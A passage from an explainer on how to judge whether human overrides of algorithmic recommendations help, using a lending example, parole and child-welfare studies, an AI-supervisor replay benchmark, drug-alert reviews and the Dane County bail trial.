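|---|---|---|---|---|
| By drawing lots | 7.2 on average | 12% | −14 | −14 |
| As in the example | 20 | 10% | −20 | +50 |
| With perfect foresight | 60 | 3.75% | −39 | +250 |

Better officers score lower under this method, so a lender that used it to decide which officers should keep their discretion would take discretion away from the best ones first.

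A more careful analyst would compare the refused applicants only with approved applicants who had the same score, income and credit history. This works if, among applicants with the same record, those the officer refused would have defaulted as often as those the officer approved. Statisticians call a condition of this kind "missing at random". *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes this and overlap (roughly, every kind of applicant has some chance of approval) to get exact answers about how algorithmic policies perform. Without these conditions, the paper gives only bounds, and only for a particular way of scoring mistakes.

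The missing-at-random assumption is plausible when a lender's officers follow written rules and the log contains everything the rules mention. It is much less plausible when an officer refuses a loan because the applicant's shop was empty at noon or the invoices all seemed to be in the same handwriting. The log doesn't record these observations, so the analyst may be unable to distinguish this applicant from one who didn't worry the officer. The adjustment therefore works worst for overrides based on information the algorithm lacks, unless someone recorded it.

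The error can also make the officer's decisions look better than they were. If officers refuse people out of prejudice or bad temper, the refused applicants may be safer than the approved ones. If only 2 of the 60 would have defaulted, the true value would have been −40, and using a borrowed default rate of about 10 percent would have made the loss look half as large.

### The selective labels problem

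Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named the general difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In machine learning, a label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, such as whether a borrower defaulted. Labels are selective when the decision determines which outcomes are recorded. In the paper's bail example, a judge must release defendants before the court can find out whether they return. Released defendants are not a random sample, so a model that predicts well for them may predict badly for the people judges prefer to hold.

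The economist Charles Manski published worst-case bounds on treatment effects in 1990, before the statistical problem had this name. The range from −50 to +250 follows the same logic of trying every value that the missing outcomes could take. Lakkaraju and colleagues studied a setting where the problem was pressing, because developers wanted to show that a machine could outdo a human whose decisions had determined which data the developers had.

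One alternative to accepting the worst-case range uses the fact that some judges release more people than others, so a lenient judge's cases contain outcomes that a strict judge's cases lack. The method compares a judge and a model on the share of people each would release and the share of cases that end badly. Kleinberg and colleagues used it in 2018 to compare bail judges with an algorithm, and later researchers developed more formal versions. That early work mostly concerned replacing the human, V(A) − V(H). Estimating V(D) − V(A) involves a different log, but outcomes are missing there too, because the decisions of officers who have seen a recommendation also determine which outcomes exist.

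### When either decision leaves an outcome

In lending, a refusal has a known result, so only the outcomes of approvals can be missing. In parole supervision, outcomes can be missing for either decision, because a parolee may be arrested again under light or strict supervision and the log records only what happened under the level the officer chose.

Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, studied people released on parole in the US state of Georgia between 2013 and 2015. A tool gave each parolee a risk score from 1 to 10 and recommended standard supervision for scores up to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8, and a specialised level for 9 or 10. Parole officers could override the recommendation. The study looked at 8,352 parolees with scores next to a cut-off (5, 6, 8 or 9). Officers chose a stricter level than the tool recommended for 1,254 of them and a more lenient one for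 941.

Police arrested 55 percent of the parolees with restrictive overrides and 63 percent of those with permissive ones within three years. Nobody knows how many of these 2,195 people would have been arrested under the level that the tool recommended. If it could be anywhere from none to all of them, the overrides changed the arrest rate of the whole group of 8,352 by between −11 and +15 percentage points. That range is 26 points wide, matching the share of cases that officers overrode, because both kinds of override contribute to it, whereas only the restrictive ones did at the imaginary lender.

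Assamidanov and Powell compared overridden parolees with parolees whose officers had followed the tool. After various adjustments for background and criminal history, restrictive overrides were associated with an arrest rate 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points lower, and permissive overrides with no significant difference. If both results are causal, officers used overrides well, preventing crimes when they tightened supervision and saving effort with little or no increase in crime when they relaxed it.

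But the comparison borrows outcomes from agreed cases, much as the analyst did with the 10 percent default rate. Assamidanov and Powell say that officers were assigned to parolees at random, which should make one officer's caseload similar to another's. Random assignment doesn't make an officer's choice of whom to override random, though, and their main regressions compare parolees whose recommendations were overridden with those whose weren't. They recognise the risk of selection bias but argue that, because officers tighten supervision for people they consider dangerous, a lower arrest rate among those people suggests that the true benefit was even larger.

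That would be a good argument if these parolees were more likely to be arrested, but the records are mixed on this point. Compared with parolees whose officers followed the tool, those with restrictive overrides averaged more past convictions for violence (0.49 against 0.29) but fewer past felony arrests (5.1 against 5.6) and drug arrests (1.3 against 1.9), and they were about a year older. Officers may have been picking out people who would do more harm if they reoffended, rather than people who were more likely to reoffend. In that case, part of the gap would have appeared at any level of supervision. The benefit of restrictive overrides may be real, but the study does not establish how large it is.

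### Bounding the difference directly

*Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) shows that an analyst who prefers to make no assumptions can often do better by bounding the difference between two policies' values directly than by bounding each value separately and comparing the extremes. Cases on which the policies agree cancel out of the difference, and so does the uncertainty about them. Comparing separate bounds keeps that uncertainty, so the resulting range can be wider than necessary.

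For the lender's profits, the two procedures give the same answer because the 260 applicants whom both policies refuse contribute a known 0 to both V(D) and V(A). V(D) is known to be 330, and V(A) lies between 80 and 380, depending on q. The difference V(D) − V(A) therefore lies between 330 − 380 = −50 and 330 − 80 = +250, as before.

The lender might instead count correct decisions, meaning loans to people who would repay and refusals of people who would default. The 260 agreed refusals then matter to both policies, because an unknown number of them, r, were correct.

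- The officer's correct decisions number 576 + 34 + q + r = 610 + q + r.
- The algorithm's number 576 + 6 + (60 − q) + r = 642 − q + r.

Taken separately, the officer's total could be anything from 610 to 930 and the algorithm's anything from 582 to 902. Comparing the extremes suggests that overrides could have changed the number of correct decisions by anything from −292 to +348. But this range is absurdly wide. Its top end assumes that all 260 applicants would have defaulted when it scores the officer, and that the same 260 would have repaid when it scores the algorithm. They can't have done both. Subtracting first removes r and leaves 2q − 32, which lies between −32 and +88. The range shrinks from 640 decisions to 120 without any new data or assumptions. (With q = 20, the true figure is +8.)

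How much this helps depends on what the organisation measures. Guerdan and colleagues show that the gain comes from the cases both policies refuse and grows with the uncertainty about them. A lender measuring the share of approved applicants who would repay sees no gain, because that share excludes everyone both policies refuse. If the lender instead measured results in money and included the cost of turning away good applicants, it would see a gain, since the value of a refusal would then depend on whether the applicant would have repaid, which nobody observed.

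Guerdan and colleagues also tried the method on a healthcare problem with the same structure as V(D) − V(A). Doctors who could see a risk score had chosen which patients to enrol in a programme for people with serious health needs, and the alternative was to select patients using a cut-off on predicted costs. One measure was the share of patients left out who were correctly left out. Separate bounds for the two policies could not show which did better across all patients, but bounds on the difference indicated that the algorithm alone did worse.

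The original programme, however, had enrolled only about 1 percent of patients, and with so few outcomes the bounds would have been useless without strong assumptions. To get this result, Guerdan and colleagues therefore built a sample in which 18 percent had been enrolled, and also assumed a limit on how much doctors' unrecorded reasons could matter. They used a synthetic version of the patient data and do not present the result as a verdict on the real programme. Cancelling the agreed cases removes irrelevant uncertainty, but the disagreement cases can still leave too much uncertainty for the bounds to be useful.

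### Information that could fill the gap

To narrow the range further, the lender has to learn or assume something about the 60 refused applicants.

The lender could assume a limit on how much the rejected applicants differ from those it approved. If they would have defaulted at least as often as approved borrowers but no more than four times as often, their default rate would have been between 10 and 40 percent. Then q is between 6 and 24 and the overrides were worth between −20 and +70, which leaves open whether they made or lost money. If the lender is confident that the rejected applicants would have defaulted at least twice as often, then q is at least 12 and the overrides made money. Guerdan and colleagues use similar assumptions, and check how strong the officers' hidden reasons could be before the conclusion might fail. In one simulation, bounds on the difference between two policies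 still favoured one of them when hidden reasons could multiply or divide the odds of approval by 2.3, while separate bounds on each policy did so only up to 1.4.

Differences between decision-makers can also reveal some of the missing outcomes. If files are assigned to loan officers at random, the loans that lenient officers approve show how some of the applicants refused by strict officers would have turned out. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, value overrides using quasi-experimental methods designed for selectively observed outcomes. A randomised trial can help in a similar way even if no group follows the algorithm automatically, because decision-makers who see the recommendation will approve somewhat different cases from those who don't. Ben-Michael and colleagues combine data from both groups to narrow their bounds on how the bail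 tool would perform alone.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes using agreement among experts in place of the missing outcomes. If every experienced officer would refuse a certain kind of applicant, their agreement may reflect real knowledge about those applicants. But officers can also share a prejudice or an outdated rule of thumb. Treating their agreement as proof that the applicants would have defaulted would assume what the lender wants to test.

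Sometimes there is evidence about the missing outcome outside the organisation. If a refused applicant borrows from a competitor, a credit bureau may record whether they repaid. That is a different loan, perhaps at a higher interest rate, and applicants whom nobody would lend to leave no repayment record. Still, if a third of the refused applicants who borrowed elsewhere defaulted, it would be hard to believe that q was 6.

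The most direct method is to produce some of the missing outcomes, as the retailers did when they blocked overrides at random. The lender could pick 15 of the 60 refused applicants by lot and lend to them anyway. On average 5 would default and 10 would repay, so the experiment would cost about $10,000. The estimate would also be imprecise. Five defaults in 15 loans imply a q of 20, but if only two borrowers happened to default, the estimate would be 8 and the overrides would seem to lose $10,000. The lender would need to repeat this with several batches before relying on the estimate. A bank can afford that, but a court would find it much harder to justify releasing people by lot after a judge had decided to hold them.

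## Can anyone tell whether one particular override helped?

Sometimes, but the case has to be of a favourable kind. A loan officer who boasts, "I saved the bank $4,000 by turning that man down," is making a claim about one applicant. Most evidence about overrides concerns averages over many applicants, and it's easy to slide between three claims:

- This override prevented a loss.
- Overrides of this kind help on average.
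- Most overrides are right.

In the lending example, the officer's 60 refusals gained about $667 each on average, but no single refusal gained that amount. Twenty saved $4,000 each, and the other 40 were wrong and cost $1,000 each. The officer's boast would be true of 20 of the 60 applicants.

Of the 40 applicants whom the officer approved against the algorithm's advice, 34 repaid, which brings the number of correct overrides to 54 out of 100. Only 20 of the 60 refusals were right, yet the refusals produced most of the gain. Overrides that are mostly right can also lose money. If 10 of the 40 approved borrowers had defaulted instead of 6, the officer would have been right about 30 of them, but those approvals would have lost the lender $10,000.

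The lender's own records show whether an override helped if it led to an approval, but not if it led to a refusal. To judge a single refusal, someone needs another way to find out what would have happened if the loan had been made.

### When the truth comes out whatever anyone decides

If a forecaster overrules a weather model and predicts rain, the next day's weather shows which forecast was right. A diagnosis can be checked the same way if later tests confirm or refute it regardless of what the doctor decided.

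Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, use this fact to evaluate systems in which a model answers most cases and passes the rest to a human expert. Suppose the evaluators have both the human's answer and the model's answer for every case passed on, and also know the truth. The effect of passing on one case is then:

Effect = (1 if the human is right, otherwise 0) − (1 if the model is right, otherwise 0)

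The result needs no estimation: it is +1 if only the human is right, −1 if only the model is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. When a question has only two possible answers and the human disagrees with the model, exactly one of them is right, so every override scores +1 or −1. With the unseen outcomes filled in, the officer's 54 right and 46 wrong overrides add up to a net gain of 8 correct decisions.

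Averaging these scores shows where human judgement is useful. Palomba and colleagues tried seven such systems on five datasets, one of them synthetic. On a hate-speech dataset, handing every case to the human raised accuracy by only about 2 points. When the best system passed on only the 10 percent of cases where its predictions most favoured the human, accuracy on those cases rose by about 30 points. On galaxy images, the human did worse than the model when the system passed on more than about 30 percent of cases, and not significantly better when it passed on fewer. On chest X-rays, the human added as much as 26 points for male patients, but the gain for female patients was small and not statistically significant.

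These are gains in correct answers, but a correct reading of an X-ray helps a patient only if it leads to better treatment. Judging an override also requires learning the correct answer whichever decision was made, which is possible less often than one might expect. If a store manager cuts an order and the product sells out, the store knows how much it sold but not how much customers would have bought. If a hospital takes biopsies only from patients the doctor suspects have cancer, it may never learn that the doctor missed a cancer in one of the others.

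### When the recommendation turns out to have been faulty

Sometimes an organisation discovers that its algorithm gave the wrong recommendation by the algorithm's own standards. This happened at the child-welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that shows these workers a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool rates a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, it marks the case as a "mandatory screen-in". A worker can still decide not to investigate, but needs a supervisor's approval.

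A glitch then made the tool misread some of its inputs, often as zeros, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen, using 11,802 referrals.

The workers relied on more than the score on the screen. When that score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of the cases whose score should have been higher, but only about 30 percent of the others. They investigated 66 percent of all cases marked as mandatory, and 57 percent of those marked as mandatory by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that workers could still listen to the call and look up the family in the county's records, which had the correct information. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed.

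This supports a limited claim about a single case. If the screen showed 12, the correct score was 19 and the worker investigated anyway, the worker made up for a known error by doing what the tool would have encouraged if it had been working.

The corrected score does not show that the investigation helped a child. It is still only a prediction, and a family with a high score may not need help. After the county introduced the tool, 56 percent of investigated referrals led to neither services for the family nor a link to an already open case.

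Among investigated cases in the study with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county accepted for services more than half of those whose score was an underestimate, compared with 15 percent of the others. The workers apparently picked out more serious cases. But acceptance is another official's judgement, made only for families the county has investigated. Nobody knows how the same children would have fared if the worker had left the family alone.

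A later paper with the same main title, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, found that the glitch was more likely to give certain kinds of case a wrong score. Compared with cases that had the same correct score and displayed it properly, cases shown with too low a score had about 1.7 times the odds of being investigated and, once investigated, about 2.8 times the odds of leading to services or a reopened case. If workers had only been correcting for the glitch, they would have treated the two groups alike. The difference suggests that the underestimated cases were more dangerous in ways that even the correct score did not capture, and that workers were reacting to that danger rather than noticing an error in the score.

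There is less evidence about mistaken "mandatory" labels. Fogliato and colleagues found only 41 such cases in their sample, so the 57 percent in the earlier paper is probably based on few cases as well. Workers in the later sample seemed more likely to investigate when they saw a mistaken label, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. With so few cases, this is only weak evidence that workers sometimes deferred to a wrong label.

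### When someone can run the case again

A software developer can often return a computer system to an earlier state, which nobody can do for a family after the phone call. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses this to measure what a single intervention achieved. In its experiments, an AI agent, the "worker", does office jobs for a simulated online retailer, such as refunding customers and correcting stock records. Before each irreversible action, a second AI model, the supervisor, sees the work so far and may replace the action with another, but only once per run. The supervisor isn't told whether the worker is on course to succeed or fail.

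If the supervisor intervenes, the researchers score the intervention as follows:

1. They restore the retailer's systems to their state just before the intervention, by repeating every recorded action and checking that every response is identical.
2. They carry out the supervisor's action and let the worker continue alone. They do this five times, because the worker doesn't behave the same way every time.
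3. They restore the same state again, carry out the worker's own original action, and let the worker continue another five times. This is the placebo.
4. They subtract the placebo's success rate from the intervention's, and then take off 5 points as a charge for interrupting.

A worker that failed once may succeed on a second attempt without any help. When the researchers replayed the worker's own action at a randomly chosen step in failed runs, the worker went on to succeed 27.7 percent of the time. Without a placebo, a useless intervention would get credit for such successes.

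In a separate test, the researchers told AI models that a run had failed and asked each for one correction. In one run, the worker had sent a customer an incomplete email. Several models proposed a better email at that step, and the worker then succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one of five under the placebo. The correction therefore raised the success rate by 80 percentage points, not 100. Another model changed a refund one step earlier. The worker then failed all five times, whereas it succeeded in three of five when it repeated its own action, so that correction lowered the success rate by 60 percentage points.

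The live supervisors worked on 87 runs, 62 heading for failure and 25 for success. The table gives the results for all five, in percentage points of success except for the false alarms.

| Supervisor | Effect on failing runs | False alarms on succeeding runs | Net score over 87 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +45.5 | 2 of 25 | +29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +43.5 | 3 of 25 | +27.5 |
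| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +35.5 | 1 of 25 | +21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +32.9 | 8 of 25 | +19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +30.6 | 3 of 25 | +18.1 |

Only the net score includes the charge for interruptions. False alarms did little damage here, since the worker usually completed the task anyway.

The net scores depend heavily on the mix of runs, and 71 percent of the runs here were heading for failure. If only 5 percent had been, and each supervisor had performed as before on each type of run, the best net score would have fallen from +29.1 to about +2.4.

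Since the supervisors are all AI models, these results are not evidence about how well people override algorithms. The method they demonstrate could also measure a human supervisor's interventions, provided someone can restore the system. The estimate for one run would still be rough. If the worker had an even chance of success with or without the intervention, the success rates of two sets of five continuations would still differ by 40 percentage points or more about a third of the time. More continuations would help, and with software they are fairly easy to run.

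Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *READY or Not* that evaluators can test different review rules on saved records if a reviewer only accepts finished work or passes it to someone else. When an intervention changes what happens next, they have to run or simulate the case again. A loan officer's refusal does change what happens next, and the lender cannot rerun the case.

### Asking experts to judge the override

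When none of these methods is available, organisations often ask experts to review the file and judge whether the override was justified. Hospitals have done this many times with drug alerts. A doctor orders a drug, the computer warns of an allergy or a dangerous combination, and the doctor either changes the order or overrides the alert.

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of alerts shown to doctors as they enter orders. Doctors overrode 46 to 96 percent of the alerts, and reviewers, usually pharmacists or physicians, judged 29 to 100 percent of the overrides appropriate. For drug interaction warnings alone, the share judged appropriate ranged from 0 to 95 percent.

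Reviewers within a study mostly agreed with one another, with kappas between 0.79 and 0.97 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). But this shows only that they applied the same criteria consistently. Each study had its own criteria, so some of the large variation between studies may come from the criteria rather than from the doctors or the alerts.

An override generally counted as appropriate if the doctor's reason was acceptable, for example that the patient had taken the drug before without trouble. That standard judges the doctor's reasoning rather than the override's effect on the patient, though the two are probably related. In all five studies that examined injuries caused by drugs, inappropriate overrides were associated with more injuries. But comparing appropriate overrides with inappropriate ones doesn't show how either group of patients would have done if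 the doctors had obeyed the alerts.

Another difficulty is that reviewers often know how the case ended. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* reports an experiment with 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners in the Netherlands. Each supervisor read six descriptions of a trainee's diagnostic decision and scored the trainee from 1 to 10. Every description had two versions, identical except for a final sentence saying whether the patient did well or badly, which the trainee could not have known when making the decision. The average score was 6.26 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly, on a scale where 5 or below meant insufficient performance.

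*Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias in acute unplanned medical care* had a similar result with 191 participants, most of them emergency physicians. In three of four cases, they rated the quality of care lower if the outcome was bad. The exception was a case designed to show excellent care. This exception is not very reassuring, because an organisation is unlikely to need a panel of experts to judge overrides that are obviously excellent.

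People also give a decision too much credit when things go well. Redelmeier and Shafir (2024), in *Post Hoc Bias in Treatment Decisions*, presented scenarios to 1,497 patients and 100 clinicians. Participants were more willing to continue a dubious treatment if the patient's symptoms had improved slightly after it began, even though the improvement could have been a coincidence. A manager who hears that a worker overrode the algorithm and the child was fine may reason the same way, although the child might have been fine without the override.

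Hindsight would bias the lender's reviews against approvals. A reviewer can see the 6 borrowers who defaulted after the officer approved them against the algorithm's advice, and may judge those approvals harshly, but can't identify the 40 applicants who would have repaid if the officer hadn't turned them away. An officer who wants good reviews therefore has a reason to refuse more people.

Reviewers can avoid much of this problem by judging the file as it stood on the day of the decision, with the outcome removed. Hiding which decision was the algorithm's would also help. The panel could then sensibly judge whether the override was reasonable given the information available. A reasonable override can still do harm, as most of the officer's refusals did.

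### What an average reveals about single cases

An organisation that gives up on judging single overrides can still learn their average effect by running a large experiment. In the disagreement cases, it would carry out the human's decision in a random half and the algorithm's in the other half. But *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) shows that such an experiment, however large, usually can't reveal what share of the overrides did harm.

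His simplest example is a website that tests a new design. Half of the users shown the old design click, and so do half of those shown the new one. The new design may make no difference to anybody, or it may put off everyone who would have clicked under the old one and attract everyone who wouldn't have. The data would be the same in both cases, because each user sees only one design.

In an invented hospital, an algorithm recommends sending certain patients home, but their doctors want to keep them in. An experiment shows that 50 percent of these patients recover if sent home and 60 percent if kept in. Keeping them in therefore raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points, but this result is compatible with very different effects on individual patients. The table shows two extremes for 100 patients.

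| | Recover either way | Recover only if kept in | Recover only if sent home | Recover neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest harmed | 50 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Most harmed | 10 | 50 | 40 | 0 |

In both rows, 50 patients recover if sent home and 60 recover if kept in. Yet the doctors' overrides harm nobody in the top row and 40 patients in the bottom one. In general, if a is the share who do well under the algorithm's decision and d the share who do well under the doctor's, the share harmed lies between these bounds:

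- Lowest: a − d, or 0 if that is negative
- Highest: a or 1 − d, whichever is smaller

The upper bound on the share of patients harmed by an override is 40 percent, because anyone harmed must be among both the 50 percent who would do well at home and the 40 percent who do badly in hospital.

Of the 60 patients who recover in hospital, between 10 and 50 would not have recovered at home. So if a doctor kept a patient in hospital and the patient recovered, the chance that the override caused the recovery is between 1 in 6 and 5 in 6. A doctor who claims to have saved that patient may well be right, but even a perfectly run experiment could not confirm it.

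Knowing more about the patients narrows the range. Suppose half have a mild illness and half a severe one. Mild cases recover 80 percent of the time at home and 90 percent in hospital, and severe cases 20 percent at home and 30 percent in hospital. The overall recovery rates are still 50 and 60 percent, but the overrides can now harm at most 10 percent of mild cases and 20 percent of severe ones, or 15 percent of all patients instead of 40. Across both groups, the chance that the override saved a patient who recovered is now between 17 and 42 percent.

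Kallus also proves when the range shrinks to a single number. For each kind of person whom the two policies treat differently, at least one of the two decisions must have a certain outcome. The lender's refusals meet this condition because a refusal always earns nothing. If the lender could learn that the 60 refusals gained an average of $667 each, it could work out that a third of them were right, because a right refusal gains $4,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and only that split gives a $667 average. It still couldn't tell which 20 applicants would have defaulted.

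## Does the algorithm help the human, and would it do better alone?

An experiment can compare whole policies, including one that nobody has tried, even if it cannot settle single cases. In the bail experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, a human decided one group of cases alone and another with the algorithm's help, but the algorithm never decided alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues used those two groups to estimate what the algorithm adds to the human's decisions and to bound how well it would perform by itself.

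### The trial

When police in Dane County arrest and jail someone, a judicial officer called a commissioner (a "judge" in Ben-Michael and colleagues' paper) sees them after about two days. The judge can release the arrestee on a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, or set cash bail, which keeps the arrestee in jail until someone deposits the money. These hearings typically last three to seven minutes (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*).

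The tool is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It uses age and criminal history, but not race or gender, to score two risks from 1 to 6. The first is that the arrestee will miss a court date. The second is that police will arrest or cite them for a new crime before the case ends, called "reoffending" from here on. The PSA also flags people with a raised risk of violent crime. A second step combines these scores with local policy to recommend a signature bond or cash bail.

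From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, staff gave the judge and both lawyers a printout of the algorithm's results only if the case number was even. In odd-numbered cases, staff still calculated the scores, but the software blocked printing.

The 2025 article by Ben-Michael and colleagues covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40 percent of the cases in the trial. They use interim data and present the results as an illustration of their method. One commissioner, Jason Hanson, heard nearly all the cases, so the trial compares one person's decisions with and without the tool. Another judge might use it better or worse.

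### What counts as a correct decision

Ben-Michael and colleagues judge decisions by what the arrestee would do if released on a signature bond. By this standard, it is correct to release someone who would stay out of trouble and to set cash bail for someone who would reoffend. The two possible errors are setting cash bail unnecessarily (a false positive) and releasing someone who then reoffends (a false negative). The same definitions apply to missed court dates and violent crime.

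This definition ignores whether bail has any effect. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed a slightly earlier version of the same data. The judge set cash bail in 238 cases without seeing the tool, and 53 of those arrestees reoffended. If they would also have reoffended on a signature bond, which seems likely, all 53 bail decisions count as correct even though bail prevented none of these crimes.

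Imai and colleagues used a finer definition, which distinguished people who would reoffend only if released, people who would reoffend whatever the judge did, and people who would not reoffend either way. Detention prevents a crime only in the first group, so this definition is closer to what a court wants to know. But to estimate how much the tool changed decisions within each group, they had to assume that their data included everything that affected both the judge's decision and the arrestee's behaviour. The judge also read a police affidavit and sometimes heard about the arrestee's job and family, and the data included neither. Without the assumption, the trial data are enough to determine the direction of each effect, but only to put bounds on its size. Ben-Michael and colleagues don't need the assumption because they use the cruder definition.

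### Measuring a change in an unknown error rate

Nobody knows how many people given cash bail would have reoffended on a signature bond, much as a lender doesn't know how many of the applicants it refused would have repaid. The judge's error rate is therefore unknown, with or without the tool. The trial can still measure how much showing the judge the tool changed that rate.

People who would not reoffend if released on a signature bond fall into two groups. The judge either releases them, which is a successful release (a true negative), or sets unnecessary bail. In each half of the trial, then:

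Share who would not reoffend if released = successful releases + unnecessary bail

The case number, which nobody involved could manipulate, put people into one half or the other. Apart from chance, the share on the left is therefore the same in both halves, which means that:

Successful releases with tool + unnecessary bail with tool = successful releases without tool + unnecessary bail without tool

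Moving the terms around gives:

Unnecessary bail with tool − unnecessary bail without tool = −(successful releases with tool − successful releases without tool)

The court can count successful releases. If showing the tool raises them by 3 percentage points, it must lower unnecessary bail by 3 points, whatever their levels. (The published article omits the minus sign when it first states this step, but the theorem that follows includes it.) The court can also count failed releases, so it knows how both kinds of error changed.

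The counts in Imai and colleagues' paper show how this works, though they won't reproduce the published estimates exactly because there is somewhat less reoffending in the later data.

| | Without tool | With tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Released, did not reoffend | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Released, reoffended | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

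Successful releases rose by 0.7 points, so unnecessary bail fell by the same amount. Failed releases fell by 1.1 points. Together, these changes cut the total error rate by 1.7 points (the rounded figures sum to 1.8).

The share of all arrestees who would not reoffend if released could be 55, 65, or 75 percent, since the data are compatible with any of these.

| Share who would not reoffend | Error rate without tool | Error rate with tool | Change |
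|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 25.0% | 23.2% | −1.7 points |
| 65% | 35.0% | 33.2% | −1.7 points |
| 75% | 45.0% | 43.2% | −1.7 points |

The judge might be wrong a quarter of the time or nearly half of the time, but the unknown share adds the same amount to both error rates, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The comparison also works if one kind of error matters more than the other, since the trial measures the change in each kind separately.

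"Exactly" here means that the missing outcomes add no uncertainty, although chance still does. A simple calculation from these counts gives a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 5.5. Ben-Michael and colleagues also use information about the arrestees' backgrounds, which can narrow the interval, and they describe their estimates as relatively precise. Even so, a trial of this size could miss a benefit of two or three points.

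### When a signature bond means two different things

The calculation assumes that the tool affects arrestees only through the judge's choice between a signature bond and cash bail. Imai and colleagues thought this reasonable, since arrestees might not know whether the judge had seen the tool's output. But Greiner and colleagues, who sat in on hearings, report that the judge usually mentioned the output when announcing a decision, with the arrestee in the room, and that staff often brought it up if nobody else had.

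It may not matter much that arrestees heard about their scores, but supervision is a more serious problem. After release, the county's pretrial office supervised the arrestees whom the judge referred to it, with more frequent check-ins at higher supervision levels. In even-numbered cases, the office used the level the tool recommended unless the judge specified one, which rarely happened. In odd-numbered cases, the office chose the level itself. Two people with the same signature bond could therefore be supervised differently because of the tool, even if the judge had made the same decisions about both.

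If supervision affects reoffending, the share who would stay out of trouble after release need not be the same in both halves, and the unknown part no longer cancels. Even a small effect could turn the estimated fall in the judge's error rate into a rise. If the tool's supervision levels prevented ten of the 705 people released in the even-numbered cases from reoffending, there would have been 212 failed releases without them instead of 202, and the estimate would be a rise of 0.4 points instead of a fall of 1.7. The county might well count better supervision as a benefit of the tool, but it would not improve the judge's decisions. The trial does not show whether supervision had any such effect.

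### What showing the tool changed

The judge did pay attention to the tool. The Ben-Michael and colleagues preprint gives the full table of agreements and disagreements.

| Judge's decision | Tool's recommendation | Without tool | With tool | Behaviour on a signature bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 | Recorded |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 | 162 | Recorded |
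| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 | 70 | Missing |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 | Missing |

When the tool recommended cash bail, the judge released 57 percent of arrestees without seeing the recommendation and 48 percent after seeing it. When it recommended a signature bond, the judge set cash bail for 15 percent without seeing the recommendation and 11 percent after seeing it. These changes almost exactly offset each other, and the judge released 705 people in each half of the trial. Seeing the recommendations changed who got cash bail but didn't make the judge harsher or more lenient overall.

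If the tool could pick out risky people better than the judge, this reshuffling should have reduced errors. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in unnecessary bail, failed releases or the two combined, whether failure meant a missed court date, a new crime or a new violent crime. They also found no significant evidence that seeing the tool made the judge better at choosing when to depart from its recommendations.

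Using their finer definition, Imai and colleagues found some suggestive evidence that the tool made the judge more lenient towards women and harsher towards men with high risk scores. That analysis depends on the stronger assumption about what the judge knew, and only about 400 of the arrestees were women.

Hanson, by contrast, told Greiner and colleagues that the tool was the best he had and that it improved his decisions. When they asked, he said he would be "astonished" if it turned out to have no effect on crime, missed court dates or time in jail.

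*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the completed trial's results for all 30 months, with two years of follow-up. The judge's decisions again moved towards the tool's recommendations. For example, among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 58 percent were released on a signature bond without the tool and 45 percent with it. But 28 percent of arrestees reoffended in cases with the tool and 27 percent in cases without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Missed court dates, violent crime and days in jail did not change significantly either.

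Danser and colleagues tentatively offer two explanations. One is that the scores did not separate risky people from safe ones very well. Among arrestees who spent at least a day out of jail, those with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than those with low scores. The other explanation is that cash bail deters hardly anyone. The researchers estimate that only about 5 percent of arrestees would misbehave on a signature bond but not if the judge set cash bail. If so, even a perfect tool could have lowered the rate of new crime by at most about 5 percentage points.

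The second explanation would account for the unchanged crime rate, but not for the unchanged error rate in the earlier analysis. A tool that sorted people well could help the judge make more correct decisions, as Ben-Michael and colleagues define them, even if bail prevented no crime. The unchanged error rate therefore fits better with weak scores, or with a judge who already knew most of what the scores contained. It also fits a benefit too small for the interim data to detect.

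A tool that does not help on average might still help in some cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues searched for the best rule for when to show the tool to the judge, considering only rules that never switch back and forth as the risk scores rise. For new crime, the best rule they found was to show it only when the arrestee had a violence flag and fairly high scores on both other scales. They estimate that this would lower the judge's error rate by about 1 percentage point compared with never showing it.

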